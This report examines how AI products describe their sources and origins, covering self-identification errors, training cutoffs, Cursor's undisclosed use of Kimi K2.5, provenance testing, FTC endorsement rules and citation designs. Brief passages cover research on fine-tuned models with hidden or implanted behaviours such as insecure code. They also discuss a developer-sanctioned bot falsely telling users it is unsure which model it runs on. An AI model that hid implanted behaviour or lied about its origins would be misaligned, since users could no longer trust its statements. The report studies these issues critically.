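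Results also depend on how exact the answer has to be. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked each of 25 current models ten times to identify itself, and only 20 of the 250 answers (8.0 per cent) gave the exact model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models never gave their exact names but named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials. A model's pretraining text predates its release, so it may contain plenty about the company and its earlier models but little about the new one.

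That doesn't explain every error. Yan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash ten times which model it was, and every answer was gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. Repeating a question can show whether a model's answer is stable but not whether it is right.

### Cutoff dates and learned behaviour

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) checks the cutoffs that models and their developers give. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news articles. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about events that nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The same model graded the tested models' answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to find sudden drops in the scores when ordered by date.

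| Model | Cutoff the model gave | Cutoff the developer gave | Main drop in its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Suppose Dr Lee published a paper in early 2024. GPT-OSS-120B could not have trained on it if the model's own stated cutoff of September 2021 is right, but could have if OpenAI's date is right. The test suggests that the model learned relatively little from that period. Early versions of ChatGPT also gave September 2021 as their cutoff, and the model may have learned the date from their answers.

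The cutoff dates that developers give can also mislead. Anthropic gives January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's average score on questions about events drops from 1.25 to 0.93 at February 2023, and then to 0.05 at December 2024. Cutoffs estimated from such scores are uncertain too, because a developer may have trained a model to decline questions about events that its data do cover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date as a firm upper limit on its cutoff, except where the developer later adds information through the system prompt.

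Models may be better at describing behaviour they learned in fine-tuning. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models could then produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure", though models may not do this reliably.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour. It detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, while an earlier method missed some and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The add-on roughly halved the rate of invented reports but didn't eliminate them. It also needs access to the model and the fine-tuning data, which a patient using the Lee app doesn't have. *Strangers to Themselves*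 (2026) finds that ordinary models' self-descriptions are generic, and observes that "nothing in training selects for accurate self-models".

Even a correct description of a model's behaviour wouldn't identify the source of that behaviour. A model fine-tuned on Lee's books might accurately report that it recommends a staged return to running after a sprain, but have no way to tell whether it learned this from her or from another doctor.

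### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Companies know which model they started from, but they don't always tell their customers. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) reports that Cursor presented it as cheap and high-performing, and described its own benchmark and new reinforcement learning techniques. Cursor didn't disclose that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot whose weights anyone can download.

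A developer soon found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", which *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* gives in full. "kimi-k2p5" plainly refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. The identifier was much better evidence than DeepSeek-V3's answer about its name, because engineers normally choose such labels to keep track of their models, whereas a chatbot generates its answer by predicting likely text.

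Cursor confirmed Composer 2's origin after users pressed the company, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, first wrote that the model had "started from an open-source base". In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Robinson said that the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

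If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as Moonshot had used on Kimi K2.5. That is a good reason to describe Composer 2 as more than a relabelled Kimi. But a customer may want to know how much of the product's ability comes from Kimi, and the figure measures only effort. Using it to answer that question would be similar to the mistake of the trial judge in *King*, who concentrated on how much of the film was new. A fairer test would compare Composer 2 on the same tasks with Kimi K2.5 and with a model that had received only Cursor's share of the training, though nobody is likely to build that second model just for this purpose.

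Kimi K2.5's licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, which lets people use software almost without conditions. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot added a rule that products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2", and *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* argues that Moonshot wrote the rule for exactly this situation.

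It is less clear whether Cursor broke the rule. Willison (2026) reproduces a public statement in which Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". A commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, but the statement doesn't say whether this one did.

Cursor could still have misled its customers even with Moonshot's permission. Under the FTC's test, Cursor had no general duty to name its base model, but the omission could be deceptive if it made Cursor's other statements misleading. If customers reasonably concluded from the launch that Cursor had trained the whole model, the omission could be material, for example to an employer that restricts the use of Chinese models. "Built on Kimi K2.5, with further training by Cursor" would have avoided the problem.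 Composer 2.5, which followed in May, also uses Kimi K2.5 as its base, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

### A statistical test of a model's parentage

If Cursor had denied the connection and nobody had found the identifier, outsiders could have tried to establish it from the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that doesn't require the weights or training data. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model (the child) should agree unusually often with the model it came from (the parent).

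The tester sends the same short, random prompts to both models and compares the first token of each reply:

agreement = prompts with the same first token ÷ all prompts

The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be". Unrelated models will sometimes produce the same continuation on harder prompts too, so a match rate such as 42 per cent means little on its own. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspected child's outputs match those of control models, which have similar abilities but are known not to be its parents.

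Suppose the suspected child agrees with the suspected parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 310. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

z = (0.42 − 0.31) ÷ √(2 × 0.365 × 0.635 ÷ 1,000) = 5.1

where 0.365 is the average of the two rates. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance. If the closest control had agreed on 400 prompts, z would be only 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 per cent of the time.

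The suspected parent has to beat every control by a statistically significant margin. Each extra comparison is another chance for a lucky result, so the tester uses stricter thresholds. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5 per cent instead of the usual 5 per cent, and the thresholds for the others rise in steps to 5 per cent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using 3,000 prompts per model. When the test had to find the parent among many candidates, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found the parents of 80 to 90 per cent of derived models (its recall). At 92 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall, a test of 100 derived models would find 85 parents and make about seven false reports. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as Cursor's critics could have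 done, precision was close to 100 per cent.

On the more varied of two sets of models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 per cent, because with more data the test also detects small similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision on this set fell below 10 per cent, partly because a general-purpose model is a poor control for one that specialises in code or medicine.

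The test would be difficult to apply to Composer 2 for several reasons. The models in the study had at most 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy retraining can erase the similarity, and Robinson says three quarters of the compute went into Cursor's own training. A negative result would therefore have been weak evidence that Cursor hadn't used Kimi. A company that wanted to hide a model's origin could also alter the model's outputs, which the study didn't test.

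The test checks whether one model was made by modifying another, but DeepSeek was accused of training its own model, DeepSeek-V3, on ChatGPT's answers. Such training might raise the agreement between the two models, and so might a large amount of ChatGPT text on the web. In either case, the test could wrongly indicate that one model was derived from the other when they only had training text in common.

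## Rules and designs for honest statements about sources

A model's account of its origins depends largely on how its developer trained or instructed it, so developers' rules matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Both documents cover parts of the subject of source claims, though neither was written mainly for that purpose.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

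OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models, by default, not to mislead anyone. The rule covers untrue statements and "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which resembles the FTC's rule on omissions. But developers building on OpenAI's models can override the default with an explicit instruction, and one of OpenAI's examples involves a claim about sources. A developer tells a bot called Fred that it is a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on the company's own data, and that users shouldn't know this. When a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred."

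The developer's instruction contained the answer, so "I'm not sure" is false. OpenAI reasons that a model should follow such requests "without trying to police the truth", and that a developer who uses the outputs to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies. This follows from the framework that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Chain of Command, which determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. By the same logic, the company behind the Lee app would bear any penalty for a false training claim in the app's system prompt.

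OpenAI also asks models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what a user does, and ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer. Some of its examples are more careful about facts than about sources. In one, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. The good answer follows a web search and cites Worldometer and United Nations data. The bad one attributes an older figure to the 2022 census. OpenAI's only criticism is that this knowledge is probably out of date, even though the model hadn't looked up the census it cited. In another example, about why one company wants to buy another, the approved answer begins "There are reports suggesting" but doesn't identify any reports.

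OpenAI wants models to rely on reliable sources when discussing disputed topics, "providing citations when appropriate". It doesn't specify there whether a citation means the model used the source or only that the source is consistent with the model's statement.

These quotations come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That section would be a natural place to tell models that they can't look up their own training data. The document is a target, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely they do.

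Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is stricter. It says Claude should basically never deceive the people it talks to, even with technically true statements that create a false impression. This is close to the FTC's net impression test. A business that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality and have it decline to reveal which model it runs on, but Claude shouldn't directly deny being Claude. Fred's "I'm not sure" would probably break these rules, but "I can't discuss which model I use" would not. Anthropic notes that some of its specialised models "don't fully fit this constitution". Its *Claude's new constitution* adds that the document also helps Claude balance honesty against compassion and the protection of sensitive information.

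Anthropic's honesty rules don't apply to what it calls performative assertions. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator thezvi, describes these as playing devil's advocate or another character. OpenAI makes a similar exception. In its example, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics. The model may credit an invented unemployment rate to the Ministry of Finance because the user doesn't expect it to be true.

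The exception makes sense when the person reading the answer asked for the performance. In the Lee app, the company asks the model to play Dr Lee, but the patient reads the result. If the patient doesn't know about the instruction, the performance looks like sincere advice from a doctor. The invented statistic has the same problem once the satirist posts it without the rest of the article.

Rules about honesty also do little to prevent mistakes. When Qwen cited a Batman cartoon for Heath Ledger's role, nobody had told it to deceive, and it had no record of the true source to report or conceal. Preventing such mistakes requires a different system design or a more modest claim about what the system's citations mean.

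### The FTC's rules on endorsements

Where OpenAI leaves honesty to developers, the law partly limits how they may use a person's name. The Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements. The Guides aren't binding in themselves, but the FTC may act against a company that departs from them.

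An endorsement is any promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, findings or experience of someone other than the advertiser. In one of the FTC's examples, a golf ball commercial that only shows a famous golfer practising is an endorsement, even though the golfer says nothing. Lee's name and photograph on the app's sales page would probably count too, even if the company had never contacted her, because the definition depends on what consumers are likely to believe. It is less certain that the answers inside the app would count, since people who read them have often paid already.

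An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. An advertiser may paraphrase it without distorting it, but must use the exact words inside quotation marks. The advertiser must have "good reason to believe" that an expert still holds the opinion. The FTC gives the example of a building contractor who praises a house paint. If the manufacturer changes the formula so that one coat is enough, it has to ask the contractor again before reusing the praise.

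This rule suits AI products because companies often replace the model behind them. If Lee tests the app in March and the company switches models in June, she has approved a product that patients no longer use. The company should ask her to test the new version before it continues to advertise her approval.

An expert must also examine a product at least as thoroughly as people with the same expertise normally would to reach the same conclusion. Nobody has settled how much testing that requires for a health chatbot, but reading ten answers about ankles would hardly justify approving an app that also discusses chest pain.

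Payment can also matter. Television viewers expect a doctor in a commercial to receive a fee, but the FTC thinks they don't expect her to get a percentage of sales, so the advertiser must disclose that. If Lee gets a share of the subscription revenue from an app she recommends as an independent physician, the company should disclose it. The disclosure would matter less for a clone sold under her own name, because customers probably assume she profits from it.

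The FTC requires disclosures to be "difficult to miss" and, in interactive media, unavoidable. A disclosure fails this test if people have to click "more" to see it but can see the endorsement without clicking. Grammarly's Expert Review similarly showed the expert's name but put the words "inspired by" one click away. A notice that is clear on a computer but not on a phone is also inadequate. The disclosure for a spoken claim should be spoken too, so a company that sells phone calls with an expert's cloned voice shouldn't rely on its website to explain what callers are hearing.

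### California's law on medical titles

California has a narrower rule for health care. State law already allowed only licence holders to use titles and letters that imply a licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, makes those restrictions enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI systems, covering both how the product is advertised and how it works. It also prohibits terms implying that AI advice comes from a licensed human. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation.

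A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr Lee" would probably break this law even with Lee's permission, because Lee has a licence but isn't the one giving the advice. "Based on Dr Lee's work" is harder to classify. "Dr" describes an author there, and naming the doctor who wrote a paper can hardly be illegal. But above a chat window, the same words could suggest that a doctor is answering.

The law covers who provides the advice, not false claims about where the content came from. An app called Ankle Helper could falsely claim to have learned from Lee's papers without implying that it or anyone behind it has a licence. A patient would have to rely on the general rules against deception.

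### Quoting, checking and declining to cite

A company can avoid some of these problems by making a smaller claim and showing the evidence for it. For example, when the app recommends walking within two days, it could display Lee's own sentence with the paper's title and page number. Ordinary software should copy the sentence from the stored document, or check the quotation against it character by character, so that the model can't change the wording. The patient can then check whether the sentence supports the advice without reading the whole paper.

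DeepMind's GopherCite, an early system of this kind, answered questions with exact quotations from web pages. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes*, report that people judged its answers plausible and supported 80 per cent of the time on a set of real Google questions. The figure rose to 90 per cent when the system declined to answer the third of questions on which it was least confident.

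The percentages don't show how many good answers the system loses by declining. If it answered all 300 questions, it would give 240 good answers and 60 bad ones. If it declined 100, it would give 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, avoiding 40 bad answers but losing 60 good ones. That may be a good trade for medical advice, but it would annoy someone asking about film trivia.

An exact quotation can still mislead by omission, so if Lee's warning about fractures is in the next sentence, the app should show that sentence too. Longer quotations are less likely to leave out something important, but they bring the company closer to the copying that publishers are suing over.

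In a second design, the app checks each statement against its cited passage before the user sees it. Suppose, for illustration, that the app drafts 1,000 sentences, 800 of them supported. Its checker approves 90 per cent of the supported sentences and wrongly approves 15 per cent of the others. The app then shows 720 supported sentences and 30 unsupported ones, which raises the supported share from 80 to 96 per cent but discards 80 supported sentences. Real checkers also reject supported sentences, as HallOumi did in the audit of Google's health answers.

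Removing text can make an answer worse. If the checker deletes "unless you might have a fracture" because the exception is in a passage that the app didn't cite, the remaining advice is fully supported by its citation but more dangerous than the draft. A better system would look for the missing source or rewrite the whole answer. Both options add computing and delay, as does the check itself.

The third design is to show no citation when the system retrieved nothing. Software can enforce this by blocking any link that isn't in the retrieval log for that answer, and by adding a notice such as "We did not consult any documents for this answer." If a user asks for a *Guardian* article and the system has no copy, it should say that it can't provide the article, not make one up. This design is easy to implement and prevents invented links. The disadvantage is commercial, because users tend to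 prefer answers with more citations.

All three designs help with support, but they don't establish faithfulness. A company that wants to advertise that its answers come from Lee's papers would also need to run the altered-papers test.

### Training a model to name its documents

Retrieval can't supply a source for something the model learned in training. Some researchers have therefore tried to teach models the name of each document along with its content. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, do this in two stages:

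1. They add an identifier to each training document. The model learns to predict the identifier from the surrounding text, as it learns to predict any other token. If Lee's paper carried the identifier LEE-17, training would make "LEE-17" more likely after her advice on walking.
2. They fine-tune the model on questions whose answers include the correct identifier, so that it learns to give one when a user asks for a source.

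The researchers used synthetic documents about invented people, so they knew where each fact came from. The model learned to cite the right documents without becoming much worse at predicting text. Varying the form of the training documents was important to this result.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on more realistic material in *CitePretrain*. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights on Wikipedia, web pages and research papers, mixed with new documents. Attaching an identifier to each document worked less well than a method they call active indexing. This method adds synthetic training text that restates each fact in several ways and links both from a document's name to its facts and from a fact to the document's name. Active indexing improved citation precision, the share of citations that were right, by up to 30.2 per cent compared with the simpler method.

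The results kept improving as the researchers added synthetic text, even at 16 times the length of the original documents. For Lee's 40 papers, that would be about 5 million tokens, which is easily affordable, but for a training set of 15 trillion tokens it would be 240 trillion. The method therefore looks more practical for a company fine-tuning a model on a small library than for a developer that wants to label all its training data.

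The identifier is still a prediction, so it can be wrong. Even a correct identifier would be weak evidence of where the model learned advice that thousands of websites repeat. A company that rents a model also can't add identifiers to pretraining that has already happened.

The most sensible approach may be to treat the identifier as a suggestion, look up the named document, check that it supports the answer and show the passage to the user. Huang and colleagues found that a model's learned citations can complement retrieval and make it less vulnerable to irrelevant search results.

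### Wordings and the evidence they need

The table below is this report's synthesis of the law and research. No regulator or court has approved the sentences in the last column, and each is acceptable only if it is true.

| Wording | What it asserts | What users may wrongly infer | Evidence needed | Safer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained on" | The text was in the model's training data. | The answers follow the text, or the author agreed. | A list of training files, or written confirmation from the model's developer | "The training data included 40 papers by Dr Lee, among millions of other documents. She had no part in this app." |
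| "Fine-tuned on" | The company trained an existing model further on a chosen collection. | Every answer comes from that collection. | The files and training records; a before-and-after test for any claim about the effect | "We trained a general-purpose model further on Dr Lee's books. Its answers may also reflect other sources." |
| "Retrieved from" | The system fetched this document for this answer. | The document supports the answer, or the model used it. | The retrieval log, plus a check of support | "Our search found this passage on page 6 of Dr Lee's paper", followed by the passage |
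| "In the style of" | The output imitates someone's manner. | The opinions are hers, or she approved. | The instruction and samples of her writing | "AI wrote this in imitation of Dr Lee's style. The advice is not hers." |
| "Inspired by" | Something identifiable in the work led to this product or output. | She would say the same, or the work says it. | A record of what came from which work | "Our designers took the staged running plan from Dr Lee's book. The other advice is ours." |
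| "Reviewed by" | The named person examined this content. | She checked every answer, or the current version. | A dated record of what she examined and concluded | "Dr Lee checked and approved this answer on 3 March 2026." |
| "Based on" | A substantial, identifiable part of the content comes from the work. | Any of the above | A comparison of the content with the work | "This answer summarises pages 4 to 6 of Dr Lee's paper. She has not reviewed it." |

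"Based on" is the hardest phrase to use well because it has so many meanings. A company with evidence for one of them can usually state that meaning directly. If it can't tell which sentence in the last column is true, it probably doesn't have enough evidence to use the phrase.

Accurate wording doesn't remove the need for permission. The statement "AI wrote this in imitation of Dr Lee's style" may violate her right of publicity even if it deceives nobody. Angwin's claims against Grammarly's owner, for example, don't depend on deception.

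### Three misleading statements rewritten

An app might put an expert's name on generated advice, as in "Dr Lee suggests that you start walking within two days." If the model produced this and Lee never saw it, the company should take responsibility for the advice by writing "Our AI suggests that you start walking within two days." If the app has a relevant passage by Lee, it can show the passage separately under her name. If the company has no connection with her and no passage to show, it should leave her out. Adding "Dr Lee has not seen this advice" would be accurate, but the company would still be using her name to attract attention to advice that has nothing to do with her.

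The second is a citation that the system found after writing the answer, as in "You can start walking within two days (Lee, 2024)." Readers would normally assume that the advice came from the paper. A more accurate version is "You can start walking within two days. We wrote this answer first and then looked for sources. Dr Lee gives similar advice on page 6 of her 2024 paper." On a small screen, a heading such as "Pages that agree with this answer" could replace the second sentence, provided the system has checked that they do. Either version presents the citation as further reading.

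The third is a model's account of its training, such as "Yes, I learned this from Dr Lee's papers." The model can't look this up, so the company should supply the answer from its records: "I can't check my own training data. The company's list of training documents, dated 1 June 2026, includes 40 papers by Dr Lee. I can't tell whether this answer came from them." If the company rents the model and has no list, the second sentence should be "The company that runs this app does not know whether the training data included Dr Lee's papers." That answer is unappealing to customers, which may be a reason not to put Dr Lee's name on the app.

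### Whether anyone reads the careful version

One objection is that users don't read careful wording, and there is plenty of evidence that they don't. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service about sharing their data with employers and the National Security Agency and about giving up their first-born child as payment.

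Terms of service are an extreme case, but prominent disclaimers can fail too. The FTC tested advertisements in which customers described unusually good results. Some carried the prominent notice "Results not typical", and others carried a stronger warning that the testimonials came from a few people and that readers were unlikely to do as well. Neither notice did enough to stop people from thinking the results were typical.

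Instead of "Results not typical", the FTC recommends giving the typical result, as in "the average homeowner saves $35 per month". It doesn't report testing that wording, but the reasoning is persuasive. With a number, readers don't have to guess how far to lower their expectations, as they do with a vague denial. "May not reflect Dr Lee's views" has the same weakness. If the company has tested the app, it could write, "On 100 test questions, this app gave the same advice as Dr Lee 78 times."

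Short labels can also create false beliefs. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label lowered people's trust in headlines, whether the headlines were true or false and even when a human had written them. The researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. A patient who sees "AI-generated" above an answer that Lee corrected and signed might trust it too little.

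An app that marks only a few of its guesses as "Inferred" could also make the unmarked ones look like Lee's own words, so labelling every answer would be safer. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate. A study of medical advice might give different results, though.

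The evidence against disclaimers is a good reason to change the parts of an app that people notice. Few patients will read a paragraph about training data, but nearly all will see the app's name, the photograph and the name beside the advice. If the app is called Ankle Helper and has no photograph of Lee, someone who reads nothing else won't learn anything false about her. The company can then put the details where the minority who want them can find them.

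Companies can also test their wording before they use it. The FTC has the burden of proof if it brings a case, but it notes that an advertiser can avoid a case if it has reliable evidence that its message, including any disclaimer, doesn't mislead.

### Credit for authors

Another objection is that companies worried about false attribution will stop naming anyone, and authors will lose credit they deserve. Authors already lose such credit, as when Claude omitted Helen Nissenbaum, and trademark law may make this worse.

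A system can credit an author without claiming to know how it produced its answer. "Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity" is a statement about the history of an idea, which anyone can check in a library. It is true whether the model learned the theory from her books or from an encyclopaedia. "This answer comes from Nissenbaum's work" is a claim about the model that may be impossible to verify. Most authors who want recognition for an idea would presumably be satisfied with the statement about its history.

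A model may still get the history wrong by crediting the best-known person who discussed an idea instead of the one who thought of it, so a statement of credit needs a source like any other factual claim. Credit also provides no payment, which a licence fee can.

A system will leave some authors unmentioned because their contributions were too small or too widely copied to connect with any particular answer. For them, a developer could publish a searchable list of the works in its training data. Lee could then confirm that the developer had used her papers, and patients wouldn't see her name beside advice she had never given.
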